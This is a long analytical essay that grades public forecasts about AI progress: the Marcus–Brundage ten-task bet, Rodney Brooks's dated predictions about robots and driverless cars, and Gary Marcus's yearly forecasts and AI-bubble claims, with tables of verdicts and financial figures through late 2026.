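for the bet to be worthwhile on average. Marcus needs only 2,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 9%. Accepting the bet was compatible with his thinking that he would probably lose, and the two men warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

A footnote weakens the inference about Brundage too. Both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. The stakes are still ten to one, but if Brundage thinks Marcus's choice of charity is worthwhile, losing the bet would be less bad for him than simply losing $20,000. The 91% is best understood as a sign of how confident he was willing to appear in public.

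The table gives the ten tasks in order. Those marked "yes" in the last column depend mostly on a judge's taste.

| | Task | State in December 2026 | Taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Probably within reach | Partly |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives | Probably within reach | Slightly |
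| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Probably within reach | Partly |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Disputable | No |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably within reach | Partly |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputable | No |
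| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction | Not shown | Yes |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Yes |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputable | Partly |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form | Very probably within reach | No |

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 also require "little or no human involvement".

The main risk with obituaries and legal briefs is that a system will invent facts or cases. Judges have penalized lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had made up. But the terms concern what a system can do at reasonable cost, and a system can look up every case it cites and every date in an obituary before it finishes. Its makers could then spend the rest of the budget on the writing. Marcus would lose both tasks, though his point about unaided models would still stand.

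The best evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level using memory features. But those games are small grid puzzles, and "almost any new video game" also covers large three-dimensional worlds that require fast reactions. The judges will have to decide how much of that range a system must handle.

### Task ten and the checked proofs

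In 2024 the proof task looked like one of the hardest on the list. Marcus and Brundage placed it among four that push the most capable humans to their limits. Proofs in mathematics journals leave out many steps that an expert can fill in, but a proof checker requires every step. For some famous theorems, teams had spent years converting the published proof into a form that a checker could verify.

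By late 2026 AI agents had done it on a large scale. Anthropic published its checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. In October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff completed the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

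These projects are far larger than the bet requires. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, he and Davis worked out an easier version, in which the system has to convert twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that take a limited amount of extra reading to reach.

That last condition is harder than it looks, because a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would convert all twenty only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Some papers may also contain mistakes, as the finite groups literature did, and a faithful conversion is then impossible until someone repairs the argument. Even so, after two proofs of this length, it would be surprising if the same methods kept failing on ordinary papers for another year. The checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the only judgment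 needed is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

### The tasks that will decide the bet

Five of the ten tasks are probably or very probably within reach, three are disputable, and two, the books and the screenplays, have not been shown. If the judges accept neither of those two, Brundage needs all of the other eight. His odds imply a 91% chance of winning. Even if the five likely tasks were certain, each of the three disputable ones would need a chance of about 97% to reach that figure, assuming they are independent of each other. Success on one task probably makes success on another more likely, so the true requirement is somewhat lower but still very demanding.

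The creative tasks are hard to assess because prizes are a poor guide to quality. Juries disagree, and they choose only a few winners from many good books, so a book can be good enough for a Pulitzer and never win one. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's check of earlier predictions, offers some loosely related evidence. One prediction was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text game as good as an admired existing one, with at least ten hours of play. Such a game, like a novel, needs a long plot that holds together and stays interesting. Two AI models helped grade the predictions, and both classed this one as clearly not fulfilled yet.

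The question of scientific discovery is closer to being settled. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is surely important enough, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so a strict judge could say that humans were too involved. A judge could also agree with the ARC Prize Foundation, which did not consider the proof paradigm-shifting innovation. A more lenient judge could reply that most Nobel Prizes have rewarded work that answered a known question.

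Alexander foresaw this problem in January 2025. He wrote that Brundage had accepted terms too favorable to Marcus, because Marcus's public statements made AI sound mostly like hype while the bet required AI to make Nobel-caliber discoveries. Alexander worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists, even though Alexander estimated that this outcome would be around the 95th percentile for speed of progress.

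Most forecasters agreed that the terms favored Marcus. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At 17%, Brundage's side of the bet had an expected value of

0.17 × $2,000 − 0.83 × $20,000 = −$16,260

The forecast is nearly two years old and predates the checked proofs, the ARC-AGI-3 results and the developments on the Riemann hypothesis, so a new one might well give Brundage a better chance. But none of those events improves his chances on the tasks involving books or screenplays.

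At the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. They expected Marcus to win the Brundage bet but would have expected him to lose the Musk one, although the two shared four tasks. To beat Marcus in the Brundage bet, AI had to complete eight tasks from a list of ten that included three at the level of the world's best writers and scientists. The Musk offer required only three of five and allowed two more years. A person could therefore bet with Marcus on one and against him on the other while holding the same view of neural networks.

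Brundage wins only if a system does at least eight of the ten tasks, so a system that did seven would earn him no more than one that did none. The number of tasks done in 2027 will therefore be more informative than who wins the bet. Marcus also predicted that no system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025, and that forecast does depend on the count.

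## Long-range forecasts graded by their author: Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks grades his own forecasts, unlike Marcus and Brundage, who chose a panel of judges for their bet. Brooks is a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of forecasts and promised to review it every January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

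### The list and its rules

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstrations. In his introduction, as quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, he wrote that "having ideas is easy," but turning them into reality is hard, and deploying them at scale is even harder. He later wrote, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that a research idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically needs 20 or more years to scale up, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

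The list covers self-driving, electric and flying cars; robotics and AI; and human spaceflight. Its dates take three forms: "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Some events have both an earliest and a latest date. Brooks colors a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic, as he explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020).

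Brooks says he has never changed the original wording of his predictions, but his scorecards differ in at least one place. The 2020 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first driverless taxi service, and later ones give 2021. The grade is the same with either date.

Most of the list is about how fast technology spreads, so Brooks could be right about it and wrong about neural networks. Driverless cars, for example, can be late because of cost or regulation. But he also doubts neural networks themselves. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he wrote that AI was "probably a few hundred years away" from where most people thought it was. The scoring below leaves out his predictions about spaceflight, electric and flying cars, underground car tunnels and city traffic bans because they have little to do with neural networks.

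### The AI and robotics forecasts

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical press reports on the limits of deep learning | By 2018 | Right | Hit |
| Popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right | Miss |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Too pessimistic | Not scorable |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing test | Not before 2022 | Right | Not scorable |
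| An agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right | Mixed |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration not before 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Mixed |
| Robot carries a package from van to hallway (demonstration) | Not before 2025 | Right | Hit |
| Robot gets around almost any US home (demonstration) | Not before 2026 | Right | Hit |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | None yet | Open |
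| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | None yet | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | None yet | Open |
| Robot with a real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding of people | Not before 2050 | None yet | Not scorable |

In January 2020 Brooks did not count his forecast about the popular press as correct, because opinion writers were declaring deep learning finished but reporters were not. A year later he did, saying that The Economist and others had accepted that deep learning had been "oversold". But a method can be oversold without being finished, so the forecast failed by the standard he had used the year before.

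The "next big thing" is the most informative prediction, because Brooks gave it a latest date as well as an earliest one. He wrote in 2018 that it would be something people were already working on. By January 2022, the only candidates he saw came out of deep learning, including the transformers behind large language models. He wrote that if nothing else turned up, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), he thought researchers were converging on neurosymbolic systems.

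In January 2024 Brooks judged that the next big thing was the large language model. He gave himself full credit because ChatGPT had dominated public discussion in 2023 and the key paper on transformers dated from 2017. But a large language model is a deep network, so it is not "beyond deep learning", as he had recognized two years earlier. The forecast was correct if "the next big thing" means the next subject of general excitement, but it stays open until the end of 2027 if it means a different method.

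Brooks was harder on himself about his prediction of a conversational agent. In January 2024 he counted it as half done, because people could talk aloud with ChatGPT and it did not fall into obvious patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, since such an agent would still need a memory for past events and probably continuous updating. Yet ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, which arguably satisfies the wording of his 2018 prediction. His low opinion of language models may have kept him from counting the prediction as correct.

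As of January 2026, Brooks knew of no demonstration in which a home robot crossed a cluttered home and climbed even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which can scramble over obstacles but are unsafe around children and do nothing else useful. His original wording did not exclude them. Still, climbing the stairs in a few houses would not amount to getting around "just about any US home", so the forecast is a hit.

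The comparisons with animals and children have no agreed tests. Brooks describes the mouse-level system as one for which no day repeats another, and he wrote in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain this. The dog-like robot only has to "seem" intelligent and faithful, so a survey of dog owners could settle that prediction. No experiment could establish that a robot has a "real idea about its own existence".

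### What he missed about language models

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks judged that his list had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had foreseen large language models. He had the date right, which he called lucky, but "had no idea it would be LLMs". He defended the vagueness by saying that he had forecast the speed of research, hype and deployment, and had never claimed to know what people would invent. He named the growth in total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 to 582, as his biggest surprise in eight years.

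Brooks's comments on language models have proved less accurate than the list. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he told readers to calm down. He predicted that language models "may find a niche", that their novelty would wear off, and that they were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems. The first prediction was wrong, since the fast-growing revenue of AI companies shows that language models have found far more than a niche. The last is still unresolved. In 2024 he wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", by any reasonable definition of the word. By January 2026 he accepted that coding assistants had made "real progress", though in what he considered a narrow field. He gave no dates for his January 2023 predictions, so they never entered his tables and did not affect his score.

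### When is a taxi driverless?

In his list of forecasts about cars, Brooks wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations", even in a restricted area, before 2032. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo, a company that grew out of Google, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count the forecast as a miss. That year he introduced a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that only appear to have happened.

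Brooks discounts Waymo because remote staff help its cars. The staff do not steer, but when a car is stuck, they can look through its cameras and direct it, for example, around a truck that won't move. Brooks cites reports that this happens every mile or two, though the companies do not advertise the rate. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that the help matters. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights that day, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

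Brooks had already stated this standard in January 2019, years before Waymo opened to the public in San Francisco, so he did not invent it to save the forecast. He wrote then that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". He also disputes that passengers can choose any destination. In August 2026 he reported that a Waymo had left him somewhere other than his house, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

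It is at least as natural to read the evidence the opposite way and count Waymo's cars as driverless taxis. Someone who advises a car every mile or two is not operating it, and passengers ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo told its customers that it had provided four million rides in 2024. Being dropped off half a block from home is annoying, but most people would still call the service a taxi.

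Brooks has not always applied the strict standard himself. One night in May 2022 he took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, a service owned by General Motors, to destinations he and a friend chose in an app. In January 2023 he called the service "truly driverless", but he withdrew the description after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. So by his own account in early 2023, something close to the service he had forecast for 2032 or later already existed. He had some reason not to count it, because Cruise ran only late at night and made him walk to meet the car, but he left the row for that forecast in his table without a comment.

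In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) then relaxed the standard for another forecast, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, by counting services with remote staff. This makes the forecast easier to refute, but it is unlikely to affect the result, because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. If he also counted such services for the 2032 forecast, that forecast would be wrong by about eight years.

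The 2032 forecast is the only one on the car list so far whose grade depends on the definition of "driverless". Two fair readings give different results, so the verdict is mixed. By contrast, Brooks had said that driverless service would not reach ten cities before 2025, and Waymo operated in only three at the start of that year, so that forecast was right whether or not cars with remote staff count as driverless. The average distance between requests for help would be much more useful than the word "driverless", and Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the industry's key metric.

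### Compared with someone who always says "not yet"

Brooks published the house-cleaning post in July 2026 to retire his long tables, since few of the remaining dates were close. He first settled seven forecasts early. In six of them he had predicted that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028, and he marked all six as right. They concerned taxis in fifty cities, city districts reserved for driverless cars, electric car sales, robots that help the elderly, robots that deliver packages to the door and regular tourist flights to orbit. In the seventh he had predicted that short tourist flights into space would run more than once a week by 2026, and he marked it as too optimistic. He is very probably right about all seven, but the dates of the first six have not arrived, so those within the scope of this scoring remain open here.

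Fifteen of the dates on Brooks's AI, robotics and driverless-car lists had arrived by December 2026, if each date counts separately. This leaves out his forecast that academics would discuss the limits of deep learning "by 2017", which he published the day after that deadline passed. Twelve of the 15 are no-earlier-than forecasts, and six of those are in the table above. The other six concern two kinds of freeway lane for driverless cars, a first limited taxi service, taxis in ten cities, package delivery vehicles and garages where cars park themselves.

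Brooks can be compared with a hypothetical forecaster who knows nothing about robots, uses Brooks's dates and always predicts that the event will not have happened by then. The table counts a mixed verdict as half a point and omits the two forecasts that cannot be scored.

| | Brooks | Always "not yet" |
|---|---|---|
| No-earlier-than forecasts, by his own grades | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Other forecasts, by his own grades | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
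| **Total by his own grades** | **13 of 15 (87%)** | **12 of 15 (80%)** |
| No-earlier-than forecasts, by the verdicts here | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other forecasts, by the verdicts here | 1.5 of 3 | 1.5 of 3 |
| **Total by the verdicts here** | **11.5 of 13 (88%)** | **11.5 of 13 (88%)** |

Brooks and this rival cannot differ on a no-earlier-than forecast, because such a forecast amounts to "not yet". His skill score against the rival therefore cannot rise above zero on those items. They differ on only three forecasts, and their exact tie depends on the verdict on the popular-press forecast. If the disputed taxi forecast were counted as a miss, both would lose a point.

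The comparison is somewhat unfair to Brooks. In 2018 "not yet" was an unpopular answer, and people called him a pessimist. He had collected promises from car industry executives for the years up to 2025, and none came true on time. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, welcomed his scorecard as a relief from the "relentless promises by commercial tech promoters". The imaginary rival also had to borrow Brooks's dates, and choosing a date takes judgment, because "not before 2032" is a much riskier claim than "not before 2019".

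But a no-earlier-than forecast can be right even when its date is much too early. The freeway lanes that Brooks ruled out before 2021 still do not exist, and he would have been just as right if he had written 2026. Companies had ignored both the lanes and the self-parking garages, and in January 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something nobody was working on would not happen. He recolored one of the lane forecasts as too optimistic, which is stricter than his rules required. He also tends to treat his earliest dates as estimates. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots as products, 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had shown a working prototype, although slow progress can only make a no-earlier-than forecast more likely to be right.

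### Open forecasts for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five new forecasts for the years up to January 1, 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In the one about large language models, he predicts that models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid, and that developers will surround the models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". The second prediction is already close to true, since companies routinely add filters and checks.

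The first half will be a miss if the most widely used and trusted systems of 2035 still cannot trace their answers to particular data. The grader will have to decide what counts as tracing. Brooks accepts the links that Google's Gemini attaches to its answers as a step in this direction, but a link to a web page does not identify the training data that shaped the answer.

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. "Pathetic" is vague, but his January 2026 scorecard describes two human skills that could serve as tests. People can grasp things they cannot see and handle several small objects at once in one hand, and he had not seen any robot maker demonstrate either skill. A robot on sale in 2035 that did both at a useful speed would prove the forecast wrong. At least one company's chief executive expects humanoids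 in 10% of US households by 2030, so this forecast is riskier than most of those from 2018. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, but he also has a commercial interest because his current company sells warehouse robots of a different design.

He adds that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for people to stand close to "without new types of mechanical systems". Today's machines keep their balance by pumping a lot of energy into their legs very quickly, and if that fails, the energy goes into the fall. Regulatory approval of a walking robot for use beside people with no barrier could serve as a test. But the condition about new mechanical systems makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The maker of a safe humanoid would probably have changed the legs, and Brooks could say that was the new type of system he meant.

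## Yearly forecasts and a scored archive: Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus writes a new list of forecasts for each year, so readers can see within twelve months whether he was right, whereas Rodney Brooks wrote one main list in 2018 and has graded it ever since. By his own count, Marcus got all seven of his forecasts for 2024 right, and sixteen of the seventeen he was most confident about for 2025. He has had less success with a longer-running forecast that the AI industry would prove to be a financial bubble.

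### Seven forecasts for 2024

Marcus summarized his seven predictions for 2024 in a tweet that March. At the start of 2025, he called all of them "pretty much right on the money" in *Review of past predictions*, with a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI forecasters, graded the list again in 2025 at Marcus's request. For each forecast, Habryka wrote the opposite and asked which fit the facts better. A commentator who posts as lhl had already graded the first four forecasts. In the table, 1 means fully right and 0 means wrong.

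| Forecast for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | lhl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Right | 0.35 | 1 | Mixed |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with the asterisk | 0 | 0 | Mixed |
| Price wars | Right | 1 | 0.5 | Hit |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 | Mixed |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 | Not graded | Hit |
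| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 | Not graded | Mixed |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Right | 0.1 | Not graded | Mixed |
| **Total** | **7 of 7** | **3.25 of 7** | **2 of 4** | **4.5 of 7** |

The total counts each mixed verdict as half a point. Habryka thought a fair grader might give a total as high as four, but that five would be hard to justify.

The opposite of the first forecast is that 2024 would bring either fewer than seven such models or more than ten. Habryka counted more than twenty that had used about as much computing power in training as GPT-4, so the opposite fits better. He still gave partial credit because the number was not wildly off. lhl's examples came from nine companies besides OpenAI, so counting companies instead of models gives ten, which is within the range. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he made the forecast,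 and that people were surprised he expected so many. One of Habryka's readers answered that people who followed chip production had expected dozens since mid-2023.

The second forecast, that AI would make no massive advance in 2024, caused the sharpest disagreement. Habryka thought it was plainly wrong because reasoning models had arrived. OpenAI had released the first of them, o1-preview, in September, so his case does not depend on o3. Marcus objected that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick, that nearly everyone thought it was imminent, and that it did not come out. He has a point about expectations, since in January 2024 one prediction market put the chance of a GPT-5 release before 2025 at 76%. But he had also written "or disappointing GPT-5", so he would have claimed success even if the model had come out and disappointed people. The GPT-5 wording was also in parentheses, and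 the words outside them rule out a massive advance of any kind.

Marcus called the regrading uncharitable and said Habryka could have picked apart almost anyone's list in the same way. Habryka had counted Nvidia's large profits against the forecast of modest profits, but Marcus replied that he meant the companies that make models, not those that sell them chips. Habryka also saw one of the fastest uptakes of any technology in American history, and Marcus answered that trying something is not adopting it. Marcus is right about Nvidia, which he has consistently treated as an exception. It was too early to settle the dispute about adoption, because nobody could tell by 2025 whether the adoption of 2024 would last.

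Habryka's method helps expose vague wording, but it is harder on precise forecasts than on loose ones, so a forecaster could do better on it by avoiding numbers. The opposite of "seven to ten" includes every other number, while the opposite of "no robust solution to hallucinations" is a complete solution to a problem nobody was close to solving.

The wording of the prediction about prices left room for scorers to disagree. By lhl's figures, the price of a million tokens fell 88%, from $37.50 with the original GPT-4 to $4.40 with its successor, GPT-4o. Habryka counted this kind of competition as a price war, but lhl gave only half a point because the most advanced models were still expensive.

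### Twenty-five forecasts for 2025

For 2025 Marcus sorted 25 forecasts by confidence: seventeen high, six medium and two low. Reviewing the year, Marcus counted sixteen of the seventeen as correct but did not name the exception. The last of the seventeen only reaffirms three forecasts he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. The others fall into four groups:

| Subject | "High confidence" forecasts for 2025 | Verdicts |
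|---|---|---|
| Limits on ability | No AGI; no system does more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet; no humanoid robot is remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | 3 hits |
| Persistent faults | Generative AI stays unreliable; it still hallucinates; it still makes reasoning errors; agents are hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses | 4 hits |
| Jobs and products | AI replaces few if any radiologists; it replaces less than 10% of the workforce; driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities; OpenAI previews products long before they are widely available | 4 hits |
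| Money, law and energy | Profits from models are modest or nonexistent; copyright lawsuits continue; power use rises with little disclosure; AI safety institutes lack legal authority; the US regulates little while the world looks to Europe | 4 hits, 1 mixed |

The forecast he marked wrong may be the one that the world would look to Europe for guidance in 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI law, which gave other countries less reason to do so.

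Marcus's grades for 2025 are fair, but nearly all these forecasts were easy. In each one, he predicted that a limit would hold or that something already happening would continue. The imaginary rival who answered "not yet" to all of Brooks's questions would have done about as well here by answering "no change".

Even so, some prominent people forecast a great deal of change, including Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts graded by an outside observer, found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI. The observer also warned that people who publish short-term forecasts tend to expect the most from AI. The observer agreed with Marcus about the Brundage tasks, judging that AI could perhaps manage the reading task but not any four of the tasks.

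Marcus took more risk in the eight forecasts he was less sure of, and his record on them is uneven. He was right that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would keep getting physics wrong. He was arguably right in a low-confidence forecast that generative AI would play an important part in a large cyberattack. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organizations. American and Chinese models became more alike, as he expected, but no European developer caught up with them. He predicted that few customers would adopt o3 because of its price, but OpenAI cut the price by 80% in June.

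He also suggested that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, meaning one that most people would consider a huge leap. GPT-5 came out in August, and he found it underwhelming, so whether he was right depends on whose opinion counts. He said the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall that year, but they didn't. The remaining two predictions, that companies would adopt AI tentatively and that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent, are too vague to score.

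### From "dud" to "game over"

In August 2023 Marcus published "What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?", an essay mainly about money. Communications of the ACM's *Gary Marcus Author Archives* lists its subtitle as "Some possible economic and geopolitical implications." Marcus noted that investors were counting on trillion-dollar markets when revenue was rumored to be only hundreds of millions of dollars. He accepted that revenue could grow a thousandfold but thought nobody should assume it.

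His next essay explained why he expected OpenAI to lose its lead, prices to fall and profits to be scarce. His reason, as he later summarized it, was that every company was training similar models with similar techniques and data.

The two largest companies that mainly sell language models have since reported enough figures to check those forecasts:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
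| Operating result, same quarter | Loss of about $10.9 billion | Loss, after a profit the quarter before |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar it took in, down from about $1.50 the quarter before. Anthropic returned to a loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Marcus attributes its one profitable quarter partly to heavy subsidies from Musk.

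Marcus was right that profits would be hard to make. He was also right that OpenAI would lose its lead, at least in revenue, though few people would have guessed in August 2023 that Anthropic would overtake it. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

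His doubts about revenue have fared worse. The two companies together took in $27 billion in one quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year, more than a hundred times the industry revenue he cited in 2023.

He was also wrong about investors. In his review of 2024, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that OpenAI would get another large funding round, which it then did at a valuation of more than $150 billion. In November 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its valuation would have to fall by 88% to return to the level that had surprised him, so even a severe crash now would not make his earlier warnings good investment advice.

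Marcus kept predicting the end of the bubble anyway. In September 2025 he called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". In October 2026, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, he compared the leading AI companies to WeWork, the office rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. On November 13 he wrote that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%, and that this looked like a bubble popping. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have finally popped and that Anthropic's shares would be hard to sell.

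Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Tangermann, in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026), put the company's value at more than $1.3 trillion; it was $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Both figures are well below the $2 trillion Anthropic had hoped for. Marcus had written six days before the offering that the company would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, which was a good estimate. But investors had not lost faith in AI, since they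 paid 17% over the offer price in a falling market.

It is too early to say whether the bubble has burst. Share prices fell in November, but partly because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month, and Marcus expected the interim chief to stop financing other AI companies. But according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the company reinstated Huang on November 23, so the financing may continue.

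Marcus has seldom given a date or a threshold for the crash. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two other people agreed that a crash would mean meeting two of three criteria by the end of 2026. The skeptic put up $5,000 against $25,000, odds that imply about a 17% chance of a crash. The other bettor asked to be paid before the year ended because AI companies' revenue had already passed the agreed levels.

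A company can lose money on a useful product, so its losses do not show whether the technology works. They also do not show that progress has stalled, because training new models is one of the main expenses. Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. Revenue is also imperfect evidence of usefulness, because customers who pay less than the full cost might leave if prices rose. But many readers take "dud" to mean that the product is unprofitable, useless and at a technical dead end, and the figures support only the claim that it is unprofitable.

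### The list for 2026

Marcus made fewer forecasts for 2026. The year has less than four weeks left, so these verdicts are provisional.

| Forecast | State in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | No system can do everything that people can, and robots are far behind | Hit for 2026, open for 2027 |
| Home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | In July, Brooks still knew of no working prototype | Hit |
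| More work on world models and neurosymbolic systems | LeCun's company builds world models, and a hybrid system did well on ARC-AGI-3's public games | Hit |
| People will see 2025 as the peak of the bubble | The record share sale and trillion-dollar valuations came in 2026 | Miss |
| AI will be an issue in the midterm elections | Opponents of data centers won control of Congress | Hit |
| His forecasts will be less accurate than in 2025 | One miss in the five above | Hit |

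Whether Marcus's forecast about AGI holds depends on how AGI is defined. In his 2022 offer to Musk, he proposed to recognize AGI if AI could do three of five tasks. Three are now probably within reach. When he made the forecast, he wrote that hardly anyone would publicly disagree with it anymore, but by the standard in his offer it was riskier than it seemed.

He hedged his bubble forecast by adding that valuations might "go up before they fall". If that includes a year of record prices, hardly anything could refute the forecast, and only later opinion could confirm it. His own posts also count against the forecast, since he wrote in October 2026 that people had been talking about the highest valuations that May.

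The midterm forecast was more informative. Tangermann reports that lawmakers who campaigned against data centers will take control of Congress early in 2027. Marcus also wrote that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, a forecast too hedged to grade.

He expected to do worse because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas and therefore harder to predict. With so few forecasts, one miss among the other five was enough to make this one right, since four out of five is a lower share than his sixteen out of seventeen in 2025. If the other five had all come true, this forecast could not have been graded consistently. Counting it as right would have given him six out of six, which is better than in 2025 and would have made it wrong, while counting it as wrong would have given him five out of six, which is worse than in 2025 and would have made it right.

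### A dataset of 2,218 claims

An annual list contains only the forecasts its author chose to include. Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this selection by grading the testable claims in all of Marcus's Substack posts since May 2022. According to *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a summary of the project, he extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts and scored them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

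Language models analyzed the material in two separate pipelines. In one, Claude labeled each claim by type and target, then judged whether events had supported it. In the other, ChatGPT grouped the material into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation. Goldblatt treated the ChatGPT pipeline as a conservative check and then reconciled the two sets of results.

Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and that his specific technical criticisms held up best. In a Hacker News discussion that Frontpage reproduces, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a bubble were contradicted. He added that the evidence most strongly contradicted claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and that Marcus made more of these claims even as the contradictions accumulated.

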